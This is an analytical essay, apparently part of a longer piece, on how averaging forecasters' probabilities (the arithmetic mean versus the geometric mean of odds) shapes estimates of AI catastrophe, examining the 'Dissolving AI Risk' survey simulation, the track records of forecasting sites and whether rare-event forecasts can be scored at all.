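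Much of the spread comes from treating the same facts differently. About half of megafauna species, the largest animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff enters this as 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and the other seven caused no known extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides 50% by eight and enters 6.25%. Dividing by the 450 primate species instead gives a third entry of 0.11%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the three is 18.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.0%.

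The 6.25% is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for eight species, one at 50% and seven at zero. Their geometric mean of odds would be zero. An exercise that pools such entries by the geometric mean of odds has therefore already used the arithmetic mean to produce them.

Some of the published averages can't be right as they stand. A weighted mean can't lie outside the range of its inputs if the weights add up to 1. But for the chance that a current AI system kills 8 billion people, the geometric mean is 0.139%, above the highest estimate in the class, 0.104%. For the share of the economy that AI might take over, the arithmetic mean is 30.5%, below the lowest estimate, 34.3%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and the ratio of 116 for extinction is better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

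## Why did one survey yield both 1.6% and 9.7% for AI catastrophe?

Both figures are averages of the same 5,000 simulated estimates, which have an arithmetic mean of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. The estimates were produced for a 2022 essay by randomly mixing 42 people's answers to a six-part survey and multiplying them. If each estimate describes a world we might be living in, the arithmetic mean is the right one to bet on. But the mixing lowers both figures, and when the same people gave a single overall probability, their answers averaged 23.2%.

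### The survey

Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) for a contest run by the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. The fund thought that if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, there was a 15% chance that they would lose control of it with catastrophic results. It offered prizes for arguments that would move this figure below 7% or above 35%. Of the survey's two results, 1.6% and 9.65%, only the first would therefore count as a major challenge to the fund's estimate.

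Froolow started from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5%, which he later revised to about 10%. Froolow dropped the deadline and the question of whether anyone would build AGI, and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. The respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of the 42 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

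| Step, assuming AGI exists and the earlier steps happen | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe ("aligned") AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
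| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer about the overall risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages for the steps and the direct answers are geometric means of odds. That method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed those answers to 1% and 99%. This meant someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%. Replacing each 0% with 0.1% instead of 1% would have lowered the simulated geometric mean by only about a twentieth.

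### The simulation

Froolow borrowed the next stage from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when many estimates imply there should be plenty. For each simulated world, a computer picks one respondent's answer to the first step at random, then picks again for the second step, and so on through all six. It multiplies the answers to get that world's risk of catastrophe.

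About half of the 5,000 worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

So many results are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that.

Froolow described the method as turning a naive estimate of 18.7%, which ignores uncertainty about the steps, into an estimate of 1.6% that includes it. But uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself make a catastrophe less likely. When the computer draws each step independently, the expected product is the product of the averages:

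mean of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = (mean of p₁) × (mean of p₂) × … × (mean of p₆).

A commenter pointed out that this made the simulation unnecessary for finding the arithmetic mean. Froolow checked by multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulated 9.65%. He attributed the difference to missing survey answers. If all 42 people had agreed on the arithmetic mean at every step, the result would also have been 9.74%. The drop to 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

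### Two steps by hand

Suppose a catastrophe requires only two steps, and two people respond to the survey. The worried one gives each step a 95% chance, and the sceptical one gives each step 10%. The simulation then has four equally likely results.

| First step from | Second step from | Risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Worried | 90.25% | 9.256 |
| Worried | Sceptical | 9.5% | 0.105 |
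| Sceptical | Worried | 9.5% | 0.105 |
| Sceptical | Sceptical | 1% | 0.0101 |

The four risks add up to 110.25%, so their arithmetic mean is 27.6%. This is the same as averaging 95% and 10% to get 52.5% for each step and then squaring it.

The geometric mean of the four odds is the fourth root of 0.00103, or 0.179, which is a probability of 15.2%.

We can also apply the geometric mean of odds to each step before multiplying, as Froolow did to get 18.7%. The odds for a step are 19 and 0.111, and their geometric mean is 1.45, which is a probability of 59.2%. Squaring that probability gives 35.1%, more than twice the result of averaging at the end.

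The geometric mean of odds can be above or below the arithmetic mean, depending on whether we average before or after multiplying the steps' probabilities. Within a step, 95% is further from 50% than 10% is on the log odds scale, so it raises the average. After multiplication, three of the four results are below 10%, and they lower the average. The pattern is the same in the survey, where the geometric mean of odds gives 18.7% if we average first and 1.6% if we average last, while the arithmetic mean gives about 9.7% either way.

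### The bet

A commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no role in the contest, objected that the fund had asked for fair betting odds. Ross argued that finding those odds requires taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities across the worlds we might be in.

Ross's first example works against the geometric mean of probabilities, but Froolow had used the geometric mean of odds. In the example, someone flips a fair coin to choose between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chosen coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The geometric mean of the odds gives the correct 50%, because 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out.

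The second example works against the odds version too. You win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you consider both equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0985, or a probability of 9.0%. (Ross gave the figure as 9.85%, which is the odds before conversion.)

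Now suppose you can take a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. At 25%, the bet is worth $5 on average:

(0.25 × $80) − (0.75 × $20) = $5.

If the chance of winning were 9.0%, the bet would lose about $11 on average, so someone who trusted the geometric mean would turn it down. That would be a mistake, because if a thousand people took the bet, each with a second coin picked at random from the two types, about 250 of them would win.

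The simulated worlds have the same problem. In 7.6% of them, the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall chance of catastrophe, so the overall chance must be more than 1.6%.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox obscures this. Froolow quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that none exist, so the average is a bad guide to whether we should expect aliens. The AI simulation, however, produces probabilities, not numbers of civilisations. As another commenter noted, if the coin decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, then the risk is 18%.

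### Forty-two opinions or 5,000 worlds?

Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and thought the argument over averages missed the main issue. The essay's main claim is about the distribution. In one example, a house has a yearly fire risk of either 50% or 1%, depending on who wired it, so the owner should find out who did. Froolow wanted funders to put more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

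Ross agreed that the distribution matters but replied that we can divide one probability into possible worlds in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. The division helps with a decision only if it separates what we can't change from what we can. The survey doesn't show whether its high answers reflect facts about the technology or choices people could still make differently.

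Linch, the commenter who gave the example of three sources, partly defended Froolow's choice of average. Linch thought the data were more like a poll of forecasters than a set of objective chances like Ross's coins, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling forecasts from people of similar expertise. But Linch also thought Froolow was far too confident that it was the right choice here.

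Ross accepted the geometric mean for combining different people's forecasts too, and wanted the arithmetic mean only for the possibilities that a person still considers plausible afterwards. One calculation can therefore use both. Suppose you hear forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.1% and settle on 1% as the middle of the range, but still think that 0.2%, 1% and 5% are equally plausible. Your own probability should then be the arithmetic mean of those last three, or 2.1%.

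The simulation does neither of these properly. Each respondent gave one number per step, so the spread comes entirely from disagreement between people. One commenter imagined a respondent who is certain that the risk is 50% and another who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, both of whom would write 50%. If every respondent were like the second, they would all see two very different possible worlds, but the simulation would show only one.

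The simulated estimates aren't the respondents' opinions either. The chance that all six answers in a simulated world come from the same person is 1 in 42⁵, or about 1 in 130 million, so in practice none of the 5,000 estimates is the product of one person's answers. Froolow also acknowledged that almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%, so that figure is a strange summary of what they believed.

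One way to make sense of the simulation is to assume that exactly one respondent is right about each step, that we don't know which, and that being right about one step is independent of being right about the next. This is the mixture model applied six times, and it requires the arithmetic mean. The essay's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends on an assumption like this, because the share of simulated estimates that are low is the probability of a low-risk world only if each estimate represents a possible world. But the overall risk is then 9.65%. Froolow could defend 1.6% by treating the data as a poll, as Linch suggested, but would then have to give up the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world.

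### The argument resumes in 2023

The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, noted that the judges, who chose from 135 submissions, did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Readers of the announcement resumed the dispute. Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds an irrelevant statistic and thought the headline should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders at first thought the method was a sleight of hand that lowered the number without any new information. After rereading the essay, he accepted that Froolow was pooling survey answers rather than arbitrarily dividing up one probability, but he still objected that a single answer of 0% would make the whole result zero.

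Sevilla replied that the arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, since a single high estimate can keep it high. Sevilla would ignore anyone who answers 0% as not taking the question seriously, and suggested moving other extreme answers to the 5th or 95th percentile. Sevilla also defended the geometric mean by citing its record on resolved questions, and saw no clear reason to treat AI risk differently.

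Froolow had already tried a similar remedy in 2022, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step. This raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers caused most of the gap between 1.6% and 9.65%.

Sevilla thought the essay's main fault was treating the steps as independent. Sevilla would have calculated each forecaster's total risk first, then taken the geometric mean of the odds. Sanders agreed that assuming independence was the bigger error.

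### What mixing the respondents does

People worried about one step tend to worry about the others. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%. One person gave four such answers, and two others gave three each. If the low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one person to give three or more.

Mixing breaks up these consistent views. A commenter imagined one person who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Their totals are 1 in a million and 94%, so if each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Drawing each step's probability at random from the two of them gives an arithmetic mean of 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the 10% answers.

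Another commenter suggested a way to test whether each person's answers to different steps were related. If they were unrelated, it would make no difference whether we multiplied each person's own answers or a random mixture of different people's answers. Froolow ran this test, and the last row of this table shows the results, alongside those for the two-step example.

| How the answers are combined | Example, arithmetic mean | Example, geometric mean of odds | Survey, arithmetic mean | Survey, geometric mean of odds |
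|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 27.6% | 35.1% | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents at random, multiply, then average | 27.6% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 45.6% | 23.4% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Froolow estimated that mixing had roughly halved the result, but did not consider this fatal because the essay was about uncertainty of a factor of ten or more. That is fair for the 1.6%, which rises only to 2.3% without mixing. But the choice of mean affects the result more than the independence assumption does. Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean by a factor of 1.8 and the geometric mean by 1.4, while switching between the means changes the result by a factor of six or more.

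Sevilla's proposal also doesn't specify what counts as a forecaster's total. For the same forecasters, the geometric mean of odds is 2.3% if the total is the product of their six answers, and 23.2%, about ten times higher, if it is the overall probability they stated directly.

Froolow thought the answers were consistent because 18.7% is close to 23.2%. But the 18.7% comes from averaging each step across people before multiplying, so it doesn't test whether each person's own answers were consistent. The 2.3% does test this, and it suggests that many people's answers were inconsistent.

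One likely cause is the long chain of steps. A commenter argued that people avoid probabilities near 100% because they feel overconfident, and often forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who should give each of six steps 95%, but cautiously answers 80%, lowers the total from 74% to 26%. The commenter added that the same bias would raise the estimate of catastrophe in a model where several things must all go right for humanity to survive. With six such things at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%.

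## Can accuracy on resolved questions settle the choice for AI catastrophe?

Existing records of accuracy can't settle which average to use for AI catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean on Metaculus, but no forecast there was below 1%. Separating the two averages at probabilities below 1% would take hundreds of questions about rare events, and nobody appears to have scored the averages on rare events alone. Forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress, and that kind of error tends to favour the arithmetic mean.

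It is still reasonable to rely on the track record. With human forecasters, the geometric mean of odds has usually scored better than the arithmetic mean. We can't test either average on AI catastrophe, so we should use the one that did better where we could test them. Sevilla made this argument in the dispute over the 1.6% and 9.7% figures.

The argument assumes that an averaging method that is accurate for forecasts of 10% or 40% is also accurate for forecasts of 1% or 0.01%. It also assumes that forecasts about AI go wrong in much the same way as forecasts about elections and treaties.

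### From ordinary questions to rare ones

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. At least half of the superforecasters therefore gave probabilities too low to enter on Metaculus, where the slider went no lower than 1% at the time.

The slider also limited how far apart the two averages could be. If every forecast lies between 1% and 99%, the arithmetic mean can't be more than about five and a half times the geometric mean of odds. Reaching that maximum takes an unusual split, with about 15% of people saying 84% and everyone else saying 1%. For AI extinction by 2100, the ratio was between about 8 and 20, so Simon M's test can't have included any question on which the averages differed that much.

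The geometric mean might not keep its advantage at lower probabilities. When one person says 20% and another says 5%, the second has often seen relevant news, but a gap between 0.1% and 0.0001% may have more to do with how each person handles small numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. People give too much weight to an unlikely event when a question draws attention to it, and too little at other times.

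Whether unstable answers favour the arithmetic mean depends on which way people err. If people are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors roughly cancel in the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean comes out too high. If they are more often ten times too low, the geometric mean comes out too low. We would need resolved questions about rare events to find out which error is more common.

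The closest thing to such a test may be *Long range subjective probability*, which scores forecasts about things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries are nuclear powers. It uses questions from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully resolved until 2022. Its purpose is to measure how well people forecast over decades, not how best to average their forecasts.

### How many rare questions would it take?

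Suppose that for every question in a set, the arithmetic mean gives 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.5%, close to the two figures for AI extinction by 2100. How many questions must resolve before the outcomes are 20 times as likely under one forecast as under the other, a common standard for fairly strong evidence?

Each question that resolves no is slightly more likely under 0.5%, by a factor of 0.995/0.95, or 1.047. Each event that happens is ten times as likely under 5%. If p is the right probability and q is the wrong one, the average evidence per question, in natural logarithms, is

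D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the number of questions needed, on average, is about ln(20)/D. If 5% is right, D is 0.071 and the answer is 42 questions. D is also the expected difference between the two forecasts' log scores.

| Pooled forecasts | Questions needed if the higher is right | Questions needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.5% | 42 | 87 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 213 | 445 |
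| 0.1% and 0.01% | About 2,100 | About 4,500 |

Once the probabilities are small enough, each further tenfold drop requires about ten times as many questions. The IARPA tournament had 100 to 150 questions a year, so 445 questions would have taken three to four and a half years, if it had included no others.

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of questions about one technology. If questions came in groups of five, and all five in a group always resolved the same way, we would need five times as many questions. The figures also assume that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. If about 2% of the events happened, the evidence would not favour either 5% or 0.5%, however many questions we asked.

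A short test of rare events would also be misleading, because the lowest forecast scores best until one of the events happens. With forecasts of 5% and 0.5%, 65 questions in a row that resolved no would reach the 20-to-1 standard in favour of 0.5%. But if the true rate were 2%, there would be a 27% chance of such a run.

The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen.

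### Why the Brier score hardly changes

The expected Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, so forecasting 0.5% when the right probability is 5% adds only 0.0020 per question, the same as forecasting 54.5% instead of 50%. Forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 0.00008, the same as forecasting 50.9% instead of 50%. Few people would care about the difference between 50.9% and 50%, but a tenfold error in the probability of a catastrophe changes the expected number of deaths tenfold.

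The log score charges 0.071 for saying 0.5% instead of 5%, about 17 times what it charges for saying 54.5% instead of 50%.

If all the events were equally rare, the choice of score would matter less, because both scores would depend only on how many of the events happened. The two scores could still rank the forecasts differently. Between forecasts of 5% and 0.5%, 5% gets the better log score if more than about 2.0% of the events happen, but it gets the better Brier score only if more than 2.75% happen.

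Mixing a few questions about rare events with many ordinary ones creates a bigger problem. Suppose that on a tenth of a site's questions, one average gives 1% and the other gives 0.1%, and 1% is right. Using the wrong average on those questions would worsen the site's overall Brier score by 0.000008. On Metaculus, the two averages' Brier scores differed by 0.006 or more, so the ordinary questions would determine which average scored better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, similarly warn that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

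Karger and colleagues recommend log scores for existential risks because a forecaster who calls an event impossible can recover from the maximum Brier penalty if it happens, but the penalty under the log score is infinite. The log score could severely penalize the geometric mean of odds, since a single forecast of zero can make the pooled forecast zero.

### Are forecasters as good on AI?

In March 2023, Metaculus's track record page showed a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction on AI questions and 0.126 on all questions. These scores covered the whole time each question was open. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the forecasts about AI looked little better than chance.

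Metaculus replied that the score of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score on all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207. It added that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on a question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd that made the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

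The AI questions may simply have been harder, but the forecasters also improved less on a simple baseline for AI than for other subjects. In an overlapping sample of AI questions, about 37% resolved yes, so someone who always forecast 37% would have scored about 0.23. The community's error of 0.207 was roughly a tenth lower than that, whereas its error of 0.126 across all questions was nearly half that of a similar baseline.

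The 2022 tournament provides more worrying evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress. The table lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last two columns pool the two groups' figures.

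| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

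The arithmetic mean does better on all four, with an average log score of 1.94 against 2.05. The gap of 0.11 is about five times the geometric mean's lead on Metaculus. But these are four of the tournament's most surprising results, and all four were surprising because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress.

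Mathematics produced some of the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

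Better forecasters may not solve the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Yet in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander calls AI an anomaly for forecasting, though some experts don't think there is anything to explain.

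### What do errors in one direction imply?

If forecasts of unlikely AI events are generally too low, the arithmetic mean will tend to score better, because it gives the higher answer when every forecast is below 50%. Forecasters on Metaculus as a whole had the opposite bias, which may have helped the geometric mean there, so its record may not carry over to AI.

But we can't use a consistent bias to choose between the averages, because we can correct for it under either one. Suppose everyone's odds are too low by a factor of three. Tripling them turns a pooled 5% into 13.6% and a pooled 0.5% into 1.5%, and leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged.

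It matters more whether the lowest forecasts are the least reliable. Suppose one person says 10%, and another says 0.1% but should have said 1%. Correcting the second forecast raises the arithmetic mean only from 5.05% to 5.5%, but triples the geometric mean of odds, from 1.0% to 3.2%. If the people who give the lowest numbers tend to make such errors, the geometric mean gives their mistakes too much influence.

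In the tournament, superforecasters gave lower estimates of extinction risk than the experts did, and underestimated AI progress by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy so far therefore gives us little reason to trust either the participants with the lowest estimates or those with the highest.

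Underestimating AI progress is also different from underestimating the chance of a catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 when they assumed that people would develop AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070. If they were wrong only about the pace of progress, their 0.38% should perhaps have been above 1.5%, which is still only about half of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and we can learn little about that from test scores.

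AI progress has not exceeded expectations in every respect. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Tournament participants also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate every new technology, and we can't be sure that their errors about AI will continue in the same direction.

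### Questions that resolve sooner

Scoring forecasts of events that might lead to a catastrophe can partly substitute for scoring forecasts of the catastrophe itself. Karger and colleagues propose building "conditional trees", in which forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe if some earlier event happens and if it doesn't. They give whether AI will pass a demanding test of software engineering by 2030 as an example of a useful first question, and whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series as an example of a useless one.

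They rate a question about an event A by how much the answer would change forecasts of the catastrophe X, compared with how much forecasters disagree:

evidence ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / average standard deviation.

The formula also adds a small constant to the denominator. If forecasters give X an average probability of 12% if A happens and 4% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 4 points each time, the ratio is about 2. For the Red Sox question, it should be close to zero. Because the formula uses arithmetic means, a forecaster who would move from 0.001% to 0.1% has almost no effect on the ratio, even though that is a hundredfold change.

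Such questions can help us decide how much to trust each forecaster, even if they don't show us how to average the forecasts. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an early warning sign a 60% chance of appearing, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if it appears and 2.5% if it doesn't, or 10% overall. A sceptic gives the sign a 20% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3% if it appears and 0.05% if it doesn't, or 0.1% overall. We give the two equal weight at first, update the weights by Bayes' rule once we know whether the sign appeared, and use the new weights in both averages.

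| | Weight on the worried forecaster | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 50% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| The sign appears | 75% | 11.3% | 6.0% |
| The sign does not appear | 33% | 0.87% | 0.19% |

The answer changes both averages a lot, but they still differ. With many such questions, we might put nearly all the weight on one forecaster, and the choice of average would no longer matter. That works only if people who are right about early signs also tend to be right about catastrophe. Karger and colleagues admit that no one knows how quickly such links weaken over time, or has an objective way to check that experts have picked the right signs.

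AI forecasters could answer far more of these questions than people can. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

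A game like this could also be used to test the two averages. Researchers could replay a position thousands of times to measure how often a rare disaster occurs, then see which average of the forecasts comes closer. Nobody appears to have done this. A game would supply enough questions, though forecasters may make different mistakes about a game than about the real world.

### Forecasters who predict each other

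Karger and colleagues also suggest reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters. They randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's answers. The teams can find out how they did within days, even if the question is about 2100. In earlier work on questions that resolve soon, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as forecasts of the events themselves.

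Reciprocal scoring can reward two teams for sharing a misconception. In 2022, for example, two teams of superforecasters could have scored well by predicting each other's low estimates of AI progress very accurately.

The organisers also can't use the method to choose between pooling rules, because they must first pick a rule to define the right answer, and that rule will then look accurate by definition. If the other team's forecasts are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the right answer is 1% using the median, 3.7% using the arithmetic mean and 1.0% using the geometric mean of odds.

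In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may have found the group easier to predict because its typical answer was low, like their own.

### Why nobody can score extinction

Researchers could score forecasts of a catastrophe that left survivors, such as one that killed 10% of people. If it happened, anyone who had called it nearly impossible would score very badly. But it would be a single event, and we would have to wait for it to happen.

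Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar flaw in tests that put old questions to AI models. If a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether people will discover alien life before 2040, you can work out that the answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't yet know it. Likewise, if someone is around to check a forecast of human extinction, the answer must be no.

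Extinction questions can only be scored if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecaster who cared only about their score should always say 0%. This breaks the usual guarantee that honesty gives the best expected score. If forecasters disagree but all put extinction below 50%, the geometric mean of odds gives a lower probability than the arithmetic mean, so it will score better on every extinction question that anybody scores, whether or not its forecasts are better.

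We would learn little about which average was right even if humanity survived to 2100. A pooled forecast of 5% implies a 95% chance of survival, and a pooled forecast of 0.5% implies 99.5%. Survival would therefore favor the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, far below 20.
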